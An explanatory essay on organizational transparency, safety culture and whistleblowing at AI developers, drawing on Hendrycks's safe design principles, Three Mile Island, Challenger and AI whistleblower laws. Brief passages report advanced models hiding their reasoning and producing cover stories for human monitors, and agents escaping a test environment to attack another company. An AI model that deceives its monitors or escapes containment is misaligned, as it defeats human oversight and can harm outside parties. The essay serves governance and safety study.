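# Organizational transparency as a safe design principle for AI developers in the work of Dan Hendrycks

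## What the transparency principle says and how it applies to an organization

Safety engineers work to keep hazardous systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, from causing harm. They build general rules, called safe design principles, into a system from the start so that it fails less often or does less damage when it fails. One of these principles is transparency, which means that people who work with a dangerous system should understand it well enough not to cause an accident.

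Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety and created MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook for university students, carries the rules of safety engineering over to AI. He lists eight:

- Redundancy: backup components, so that a single failure cannot cause an accident.
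- Transparency: operators who know enough about how the system works to interact with it safely.
- Separation of duties: several agents in charge of different subprocesses, so that nobody can misuse the whole system alone.
- Least privilege: the minimum access each agent needs for its task.
- Fail-safes: features that keep a system safe even when it fails, like elevator brakes that clamp shut if the cable goes slack.
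- Antifragility: learning from past failures so that they become less likely.
- Negative feedback mechanisms: processes that slow a system down if its operators lose control.
- Defense in depth: several layers of protection, because any one of them will have weaknesses.

Hendrycks also warns that some of these principles may be of little use, or even do harm, in a particular system. His main example is redundancy. Two monitoring systems can give contradictory instructions, and the people reading them may not know which to believe.

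### The definition and its reach

Transparency, as Hendrycks defines it, means that "people know enough about a system to interact with it safely". He gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot. A pilot has to know how the autopilot works, how to switch it on and how to override it, so that the pilot can take over when necessary and will not activate or override it by accident.

The rest of the entry is narrower than the word "people" suggests, and doesn't mention managers, boards or the public. After the pilot, Hendrycks turns to research on deep learning systems, which learn for themselves how to turn inputs into outputs. Even their makers struggle to understand their internal workings. Understanding these better would help operators keep control and foresee poor or deceptive decisions. In an earlier chapter, he uses "transparency" as the name of this research field. The book's index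 entry for the term covers the research, the design principle and a passage on moral parliaments (a device for letting several moral theories vote on an AI's choices). The index has no entry for whistleblowing or disclosure.

The section on the eight safe design principles opens with the remark that designers can apply them to the AI, to the cybersecurity system that controls access to it, and to "the operations of the organization, or system of humans, that is creating an AI". Combining this remark with the definition of transparency gives organizational transparency, the principle that people inside and outside a developer should know enough about its systems, decisions and problems to act safely. Hendrycks does not draw this conclusion himself. It is a reconstruction from two passages a few pages apart, so its details should not be attributed to him.

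The surrounding text supports applying the list to a company, which would otherwise rest on one remark. Hendrycks illustrates several of the other principles with examples of people at work. For separation of duties, he imagines a laboratory that keeps two chemicals, explosive when combined, in separate cupboards with a different person in charge of each. For antifragility, he mentions a team that examines the causes of a failure and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The book's introduction also describes the safety engineering chapter as a discussion of principles for creating safer organizations. Hendrycks does not, however, give a worked example for transparency.

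He comes closest to one later in the chapter, in his account of STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). This method treats safety as a property of the whole system of people and machines, with each level of the organization placing limits on the level below. The analyst writes down what operators must know to make safe decisions, including the operating conditions the designers assumed and possibly how one subsystem interacts with the others. The analyst also specifies what communication will keep this knowledge accurate. For an AI developer, the communication may well be the harder part, because retraining models and changing release plans can quickly make earlier briefings inaccurate.

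### Three versions of the list

The place of transparency varies across Hendrycks's three lists of design principles. The earliest list appears in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analyzing existential risks from AI. It contains seven principles: redundancy, defense in depth, transparency, least privilege, separation of duties, fail-safes and loose coupling, which means connecting components so that one failure is less likely to set off a rapid cascade. The paper describes the benefit of transparency, which "improves our ability to understand and reason about systems", but does not specify how much understanding is enough or who must have it. The textbook cites this paper for the principle but adds the condition about interacting safely.

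The 2022 paper discusses knowledge inside organizations under other names. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "leadership epistemics", meaning the awareness and prudence of leaders and the quality of an organization's collective intelligence, among the diffuse factors that affect safety. They distinguish this from transparency, a term they also use for research that helps humans understand AI systems.

A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommended five principles directly to AI labs: defense in depth, redundancy, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safe design. The list leaves out transparency and least privilege, but the paper presents the five as only some of the principles, so it does not reject the other two. It also counts transparency among the layers of defense that can protect an AI system, along with safety culture, red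 teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults), anomaly detection and information security. But transparency there means that the inner workings of AI systems are understandable and accessible.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not include transparency in the one list they addressed to organizations, and where they call it a defense, they mean the model's transparency. This counts against the reconstruction, but two other passages in the same paper give it some support. In one, they want companies to justify and report the sources of their training data, for the sake of transparency and accountability. In the other, they describe an ideal laboratory in which safety-critical decisions require "structured, accountable, transparent deliberation". That phrase, which concerns how people in a company make decisions, is the closest any of the three texts comes to naming organizational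 transparency.

The textbook restores transparency and least privilege to the list of principles and adds antifragility and negative feedback. Loose coupling is no longer on the list, though Hendrycks still recommends it at the end of the chapter. He also reprints the 2023 passage on layers of defense, so the book uses "transparency" in two senses, for models that humans can understand and for people who know enough to act safely. Only the second sense applies to a company. A developer could publish excellent research on the internals of its models while its board did not know what worried the safety staff.

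### A cockpit door and a maintenance tag

The textbook's website has review questions, titled *Safe Design Principles*, in which students match everyday cases to principles. In one case, for which the model answer is transparency, cabin crew can talk to the pilot from outside the cockpit and know a code that lets them in if the pilot does not reply within a given time.

The case shows how little knowledge can be "enough." The crew need not know how to fly or how the autopilot works. They need to know what silence from the cockpit may mean, how long to wait, and how to get in, and they need to know it beforehand because the person who could explain it may be unconscious. The door code grants access as well as understanding, so one can quibble with it as an example of transparency, but people in an organization also need both. A safety engineer who learns of a danger and has no way to act on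 it or report it is like a flight attendant who knows that the pilot has collapsed and cannot open the door.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows a failure of transparency. The reactor had shut down, and emergency pumps had started in order to send water to the steam generators and carry off heat, but closed valves blocked the flow. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but missed two lights, one for each water line, showing that the valves were shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

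Hendrycks and colleagues write that the tag covered the lights and contributed to the operators' poor awareness of their situation. They use it to illustrate the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are normal in complex systems, where small things interact in ways nobody planned. Under the definition of transparency, the event looks less like bad luck, because the instrument was displaying the information but the person who needed it could not see it.

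The President's Commission that investigated the accident listed the tag among several poor control room practices that the utility's management had permitted. Many instruments were out of calibration, and a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who sees 52 alarms on an ordinary day has plenty of information but little means of telling which of it matters, so the commission's findings are evidence against the idea that transparency increases with the amount of information people receive. The findings also place the fault with the organization rather than the panel, because somebody hung the tag and managers tolerated a control room in which tags could hide warning lights.

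The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, separately investigated what the company had passed on. The NRC's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* covers the legal duty to report, the staff's knowledge of reportable events, and failure to report. A regulator needs truthful and timely reports for the same reason an operator needs a visible valve light, because both have to act on the state of a plant that they cannot inspect for themselves.

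### What people at a developer need to know

The table below applies Hendrycks's definition to an AI developer. Hendrycks himself does not list who at a developer should know what. Each row begins with a decision, because what counts as "enough to interact safely" depends on what the person has to do.

| Person | Decision | Must know | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether to start, change or stop a training run | The limits of the safeguards, recent faults, effects on other teams' systems, and how to halt the run | Access to systems that play no part in the run |
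| Safety evaluator | Whether the evidence supports releasing a model | Which version users will get, with which safeguards, what earlier tests found, and what they could not cover | A personal copy of the model, if supervised access allows the same tests |
| Board member | Whether to approve or delay a plan, or replace the chief executive | The gravest known risks, unresolved objections from safety staff, and whether the company's controls work in practice | Code, and technical details of a dangerous capability |
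| Regulator | Whether to intervene | What the systems can do, what has gone wrong, and enough evidence to check the company's account | Trade secrets with no bearing on safety |

The engineer's row relies on STAMP. The textbook's chapter on governance supports the rows for the board member and the regulator. In it, Hendrycks writes that executives and board members must get the information they need to make good decisions, and that people outside a company also need to know whether its governance is adequate. He discusses both under assurance, the measures a company uses to check its governance and show the results.

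A pilot can learn how an autopilot works from a manual and some training, and the autopilot has no interest in hiding anything. The comparison is imperfect because a developer consists of people, some of whom may prefer that a board member or a regulator not hear about a fault. Good documentation will not solve that problem, so when the principle is applied to an organization, it also has to cover how staff treat bad news and those who bring it.

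### Why "enough" does not mean everything

The transparency principle does not require a developer to tell everyone everything. Hendrycks accepts openness as a reasonable default in research but argues for exceptions when a technology can be used for both good and harm. His example is the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists published their work on it in the 1930s, which prompted a Nazi weapons program, and the Manhattan Project later worked in secret. He argues that complete openness with powerful AI means trusting everyone who has the necessary hardware, and that a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He grants that secrecy also has drawbacks, including lost research and lost freedom for users, and that it is hard to predict which findings will be dangerous.

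Hendrycks applies the principle of least privilege to systems that involve AIs: each agent should have only the information and power it needs to do its task reliably. Extending this to a company's staff, as his example of locked chemical cupboards suggests, seems to conflict with transparency, but the cockpit door shows how the two can be compatible. In another of the website's review questions, the same door is locked by default so that nobody can enter without the pilot's permission, and the model answer is least privilege. The lock keeps out people who have no business in the cockpit, and the code lets in the few who may have to act, as long as it is not shared with everyone else.

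So transparency sets a minimum for what a person should know, least privilege sets a maximum, and the person's task determines both. But the task can be hard to define. If a company defines an engineer's job as making training runs faster, least privilege would justify keeping the results of safety tests from that engineer. If the job also includes noticing when a run has become dangerous, the engineer needs those results. A manager who wants to contain bad news can always choose the narrow definition and make it sound like good security practice.

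Complexity makes it risky to define narrowly who needs to know something, even when everyone is honest. Nobody at Three Mile Island could have listed in advance everyone who would need to know about one maintenance tag. Hendrycks makes the related point that when organizations let local experts decide, employees sometimes need information about the whole system, because an action in one part can affect another.

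A developer can restrict access to dangerous material while sharing information about the danger widely with its staff, board and regulators. A model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) can do harm in the wrong hands, as can the steps of a cyberattack the model has devised, and few people need either. Many more people may have to act on the fact that the model can devise such an attack, or that a safeguard failed last week, and this information gives an outsider much less to misuse.

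## Safety culture and the flow of information inside an AI developer

Before a developer can tell anyone about a danger, someone has to notice it and be willing to mention it. Hendrycks describes a case in which nobody intervened in time. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. Training then favored whatever people rated worst, and overnight the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that the researchers were asleep, and suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have let any of the people rating the text stop the run.

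The mistake did no lasting damage, but it shows that noticing a fault makes people safer only if whoever notices it reports it without fear, the report reaches someone who understands it, and that person can act. Hendrycks does not set out this sequence himself, but its parts appear in separate passages on theories of accidents and on safety culture, which is how seriously the members of an organization take safety and how that shows in what they do.

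### From an anomaly to a report

Hendrycks recommends a "questioning attitude", in which people keep challenging current conditions and looking for discrepancies that could lead to errors. He thinks this attitude toward the 1986 Chernobyl reactor test might have prevented the explosion. To spot a discrepancy, people need some idea of what should be happening. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, calls this understanding the operator's process model.

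An engineer who believes that a model's written reasoning faithfully records how it reached its answer will be reassured by a clean record. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories that satisfy human monitors. An engineer's process model therefore has to include the ways monitoring can mislead.

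Someone who notices a problem may still keep quiet. Hendrycks lists open communication, in which people can discuss risks "without fear of retribution", among the traits of a strong safety culture. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard Business School, named other barriers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. A rule against retaliation does little to help a junior engineer who keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question.

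### Five habits of high-reliability organizations

Hendrycks takes much of his advice about reporting from research on high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the research began in the mid-1980s at Berkeley, where Karl Weick soon joined Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Roberts. The research was partly a reaction to Perrow's Normal Accident Theory (NAT), according to which even good management cannot prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. The Berkeley group studied organizations that seemed to be exceptions, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants.

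Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published the five features that Hendrycks uses in 1999. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes their contribution as an account of what people in these organizations actually do, where Perrow had concentrated on the structure of the system. The features are:

- Preoccupation with failure: people report and study mistakes, anomalies and near misses, and look for kinds of failure that have not happened yet.
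- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people with different expertise offer competing explanations of an incident.
- Sensitivity to operations: somebody always has a current and detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practice dealing with surprises.
- Under-specification of structures: information can bypass the chain of command, and people make decisions that fall within their expertise whatever their rank.

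Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied the five features of high-reliability organizations to AI. He argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition in police body cameras, where an officer confronting an armed suspect has no time to check a false match. Hendrycks's version follows Dietterich's closely but differs in one way that matters for transparency.

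### Near misses and the right to raise an alarm

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Serious accidents are rare in a well-run organization, so an organization that waits for them has little to learn from. According to Dietterich, high-reliability organizations (HROs) treat an absence of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

Hendrycks warns that if carelessness does not quickly lead to an accident, developers may start to think that care is unnecessary. Scholars also disagree about what near misses show. Some high-reliability organizations (HROs) have had several, and a follower of Perrow can attribute the lack of an accident to luck, while a defender of HROs can credit good safeguards. Hendrycks leaves the matter open. A developer's report on a near miss should therefore include what prevented the harm. If an automatic control stopped an agent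 from leaving its test environment, that is some evidence that the control works, whereas if an engineer happened to glance at the right log, that is evidence that the company was lucky.

Incentives can discourage people from reporting problems. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents. AI developers may have a similar problem even if they offer no safety bonuses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies a model's release, or a rise in the company's market value, as a collective reward that can encourage staff to censor themselves. An engineer who delays a launch by reporting a problem may cost every colleague money.

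Hendrycks writes that any employee in a high-reliability organization may raise an alarm, regardless of seniority, which makes it more likely that somebody flags a problem early. Dietterich goes further, writing that any person can raise an alarm "and halt operations". He adds that descriptions of near misses go to the whole organization instead of up a fixed reporting path, in the hope that whoever has the right expertise will see them. In the textbook, Hendrycks keeps the alarm and the rapid spread of information but leaves out the power to halt operations.

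In the OpenAI case, a right to halt would have let a rater stop the run, while a right to raise an alarm would have helped only if somebody had been awake to answer it. Halting a large training run leaves expensive hardware idle, and some of the alarms will be false. But stopping a run takes less knowledge than deciding what to do next, and engineers can usually resume it from a saved copy. The case for letting anyone halt is therefore strong in training, but it is weaker for a deployed system that a hospital depends on, for example, because switching it off could itself do harm.

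### Whether the HRO model fits an AI developer

Of the four objections to HRO theory that Hendrycks sets out, the most damaging for AI developers is that operators in the standard examples know their technology almost completely and have used much the same processes for decades. AI developers have neither advantage. Their staff may disagree about what counts as an anomaly, and a lesson learned on one model may not hold for its successor. Reporting anomalies is still worthwhile, arguably more so, because a company that understands its systems poorly has fewer other ways to learn about them. But AI developers should not expect to match an aircraft carrier's safety record by copying its practices.

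Another objection is that safety is part of an HRO's mission. An airline whose planes kept crashing would go out of business, whereas in many companies safety measures cost money and slow the work. AI developers are somewhere in between. Customers will punish a developer whose product leaks their data, but developers have much less commercial incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its business, and said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. This is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, though it comes from the company itself.

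Some HROs may also be less tightly coupled than they look. Air traffic controllers leave extra time between landings on the same runway, so their safety record is weak evidence against Perrow. At an AI developer, coupling depends on the activity. Managers can postpone a release for weeks, which gives a report time to move through the organization, but an agent attacking a network may leave no time for a report. For fast-moving dangers, a developer needs automatic stops set up in advance.

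The remaining objection is that local experts may lack the whole picture. This certainly applies to a developer that keeps its teams apart for security reasons. But it is partly an objection to poor transparency, so it weakens as people learn more about each other's work.

A further difficulty, according to NAT, is that every safeguard adds complexity, and this includes reporting channels. If a developer has a hotline, an incident dashboard and two committees, an engineer may not know where to take a concern, and each committee may assume that the other has dealt with it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) endorses Leveson's reply that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, since it lowers both risk and complexity.

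The volume of reports can also be a problem. Hendrycks warns of alarm fatigue, in which frequent warnings make people insensitive to danger, as the permanently lit alarms at Three Mile Island may have done. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, indicates the scale at OpenAI and Anthropic. No employee could read tens of thousands of descriptions, so Dietterich's practice of circulating every near miss cannot work there unless somebody sorts them first. Whoever sorts the reports can also suppress one. A developer could reduce that danger by letting staff search all the reports, including those the sorters thought unimportant.

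### What people report and what they hide

The best-known evidence on error reporting comes from hospitals. Edmondson, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their managers more highly had more detected errors, although she had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. The rate of detected errors was about ten times higher in the highest unit than in the lowest. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores, then observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that nurses discussed mistakes freely in some units and hid them in others, and that the more open units tended to have more detected errors.

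Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably reporting more errors, not making more. The study covered only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors, so it cannot prove this. Still, it gives boards a reason to doubt that a falling incident count is good news. If an effort to encourage reporting succeeds, the count should rise, at least for a while.

More observation does not necessarily produce more openness. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a mobile phone factory in China where managers had a clear view of the assembly lines. Researchers working undercover on the lines learned that workers had found faster methods but went back to the official ones when a manager came near. Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines as an experiment. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent, and the workers behind the curtains could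 try new methods and share what they learned with each other.

The hidden practices in that factory were useful, and Bernstein measured output, not safety. In a more dangerous workplace, workers may hide a shortcut that managers need to know about. The experiment therefore does not justify hiding things from management, but it suggests that engineers may discuss a mistake more honestly if they can first talk among themselves. They would still need to share the safety-relevant facts outside the group afterward.

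It also casts doubt on Dietterich's proposal that AI systems watch the human organization for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when they find them. At the National Academies workshop, the organizational psychologist Tara Behrend described students in AI-based surgical training who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally. Engineers monitored for hubris might likewise just learn to sound modest.

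Asking employees directly also has limits. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) reports a field study at a consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of the 44 sessions, depending on how "favorable" was defined, an employee gave a favorable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. The firm was not an AI developer and the sample was small, but a board that saw only the average ratings would have missed those concerns.

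### Evidence from AI companies

There is little research on safety culture inside AI developers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

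These figures are weak evidence about catastrophic risk because the question counts anyone who stayed silent even once, including about an exaggerated accuracy figure. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show whether AI workers are less likely to speak up than bankers or nurses. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more informative than the headline number. A company's promise not to punish an employee does not bind the rest of the industry.

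Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether their unreleased models can ever be released safely. Several employees of leading developers felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. People who talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues, but they describe open argument inside the companies, including over whether to train new models at all, so employees do not seem afraid to speak. If they are right, the problem is in how concerns pass from the people who understand the danger to those who make the decisions.

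Company documents do little to settle this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI's published safety framework 75 percent for speak-up culture, citing its promise of anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and 50 percent for risk culture. These scores measure what xAI has written down, so a company could earn them even if its engineers kept quiet. Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey for staff at six leading developers, which the nonprofit AIWI, which works on protections for AI employees, has developed with Coventry University. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and what happens after someone raises a concern.

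### Warnings that do not decide

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals called O-rings might fail. Managers at the company and at NASA discussed the objection at length, and the company's managers then withdrew the advice. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not known of the engineers' objection.

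In the Challenger case, people noticed the danger and spoke up, and the listeners had the technical background to understand them. Hendrycks blames a launch culture in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights that landed safely, and NASA recorded these near misses but took them as reassurance.

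Kroll and colleagues conclude from Challenger that a culture which permits dissent is necessary but not sufficient. Dissent also needs protected channels, standing, and real power to affect decisions. They object to the idea that managers can install a culture like an operating system, and they doubt that appointing an official critic achieves much. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is not authentic. They give Silicon Valley Bank as an example of an organization overriding its own experts. Its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

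In their view, the difference is whether the organization has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive. They point to the engineers who keep large websites running. At many technology companies, these engineers and their managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have before new launches must wait. Executives can usually override the limit, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI developer could make a similar commitment. For instance, an unresolved objection from its head of safety testing could postpone a release unless the chief executive explains the override to the board in writing.

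This criticism exposes a gap in Hendrycks's account. He discusses in detail how information should spread but says little about when people who receive a warning should have to act on it. He does write that the HRO habits are no panacea, and he counts competitive pressure and the cost of safety measures among the causes of accidents.

Kroll and colleagues are less fair to Hendrycks when they cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he wrote with three co-authors in 2021, as an example of work that wrongly assumes AI is too novel for traditional safety concepts to work. Whether or not that criticism holds for the 2021 paper, it does not fit his later work. His 2022 guide with Mazeika borrowed its design principles from safety engineering, and his textbook presents STAMP, the method that Kroll and colleagues recommend. Hendrycks does warn against directly copying the safety practices of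 rockets or power plants, but he does so because each sociotechnical system has its own properties, which Kroll and colleagues are unlikely to dispute.

Kroll and colleagues still disagree with Hendrycks on two points. Hendrycks relies on the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices whose holes seldom line up, but they consider it outdated because it assumes that failures are random. They also reject the focus on existential risk from future AI, one of Hendrycks's main concerns, because they think it draws attention away from present harms.

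## Whistleblowing when internal channels fail

When managers hear a warning and go ahead anyway, the person who gave it can accept the decision, resign, or blow the whistle. Whistleblowing means reporting the danger outside the normal chain of command, either to someone else inside the company, such as a board member, or to an outsider. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks includes a short story, "Weak Safety Culture", about a chief risk officer who accepts one decision, resigns over the next and never blows the whistle.

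### The chief risk officer's silence

The officer works for an AI company that created the position only to comply with regulation. When the company wants to train a new model, the officer tells the other executives that the last one showed worrying hacking abilities, and that the safeguards against misuse are promising but not robust enough for a much more capable model. The executives reply that the safeguards work well enough and that competitors do less, and the officer, outnumbered, signs off.

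At this point the executives know everything the officer knows, so better communication among them would have changed nothing. The board does not appear in the story. A rule sending unresolved objections to the board would have put the question to people who could delay the plan. After the story, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that the company's internal audit team report directly to the board, but they do not give the chief risk officer the same access.

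A few months after the release, a hacker uses the model to try to breach a large bank. The attempt fails, but the hacker, who is fairly inexperienced, gets further than anyone had before. The public learns about the attack but not that the officer had predicted this kind of misuse. A regulator would probably treat it as an isolated crime, though it is also evidence that the officer had better judgment than the other executives. The regulator could learn this only from a record of the first meeting or from someone who was there.

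The company then considers an even larger model. The officer asks for a delay, and the chief executive answers that everything turned out fine last time. NASA reasoned the same way when shuttles with damaged seals landed safely. This was the best moment to alert the regulator, because the officer had specific evidence and the company had twice rejected the warning but had not yet trained the model. Instead the officer resigns and keeps quiet, because the company made all employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticize it. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the plan. A month after the new model's release, it emerges that terrorists have used it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

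A report might not have prevented the theft. The regulator would have needed the legal power to postpone the training run and staff who could judge the evidence, and it is unclear from the story whether it had either.

### A backup path for information

The 2022 guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika and the 2023 overview both contain a diagram adapted from Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP. It shows the control structure, from legislatures and regulators down to managers and operators, and how information travels back up. In Leveson's original, information travels from a company to government agencies through routes that include whistleblowers, incident reports and reports of changes to the system. Hendrycks and Mazeika's written list of wider factors affecting safety includes safety culture, incentives, monitoring and regulation, but not whistleblowing.

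Incident reports normally pass through managers, who can soften them or leave things out. Whistleblowing provides a second path, so it is an example of redundancy, another of Hendrycks's eight principles. But a backup is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the main system. In the story, the same people decide what the regulator hears and what the employment contract forbids, so both paths fail together. A hotline that reports to the chief executive would have the same weakness.

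A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much a regulator may need the second path. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about such incidents with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power could not get a clear account from the company. The suit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than whistleblower protections, but it quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI.

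### What Hendrycks wrote and what his organization backed

Hendrycks's writing includes a story that vividly illustrates the need to protect whistleblowers, but it hardly argues for protecting them. The recommendations after the story cover red teaming, audits, response plans and many other measures, but not whistleblower protection or a ban on non-disparagement agreements.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the center Hendrycks directs, went further in its lobbying by co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. It counted contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as employees, so it would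 have covered the chief risk officer.

The whistleblower clauses were a small part of a long bill, so co-sponsoring it is weaker evidence of Hendrycks's own views than an argument in his name would be. He also should not get credit for SB 53, the law that California did pass a year later. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that law's sponsors as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

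### OpenAI's exit agreements

About a year after Hendrycks and his co-authors published the story, it turned out that OpenAI had been using agreements much like the one that silenced the officer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left in 2024, because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to AIWI, the company removed such clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs, and Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

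In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because these protect people who report violations, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support open criticism. They also asked companies to protect employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

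The real case differs from the story in two ways. First, OpenAI's pressure came partly from money that employees had already earned, so each of them could calculate how much they would lose by not staying silent. Second, Kokotajlo refused to sign, which exposed the agreements and changed them for everyone else. The chief risk officer in the story had signed when joining the company, when there was less to lose by refusing but also less reason to think the agreement would matter.

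Contracts that keep people from talking to the authorities are a separate problem. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from raising concerns (AP, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to take issues to government agencies (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy the same year, which lets outsiders check what it promises. xAI makes similar promises in its published safety framework.

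By 2026 a departing researcher could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic over safety concerns two months before any of his equity vested. His resignation post had drawn more than 115 million views. He told the public what the chief risk officer withheld, though many of his colleagues might not accept the same financial loss.

### Whom the law protects

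California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written for this problem. It forbids developers of the models that use the most compute from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of the reports and the company's responses, except for anyone the report accuses. That exception partly addresses the problem of a channel controlled by the people it is meant to check.

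California's older whistleblower law still covers employees in every industry. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel. The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI whistleblowers specifically. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

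| Law or bill | Who | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
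| General law (California) | All employees | Suspected violations of law | A government agency or a superior |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, including former staff, job applicants and contractors | Violations of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees; the defense bill amendment adds contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | People inside the company and government bodies |

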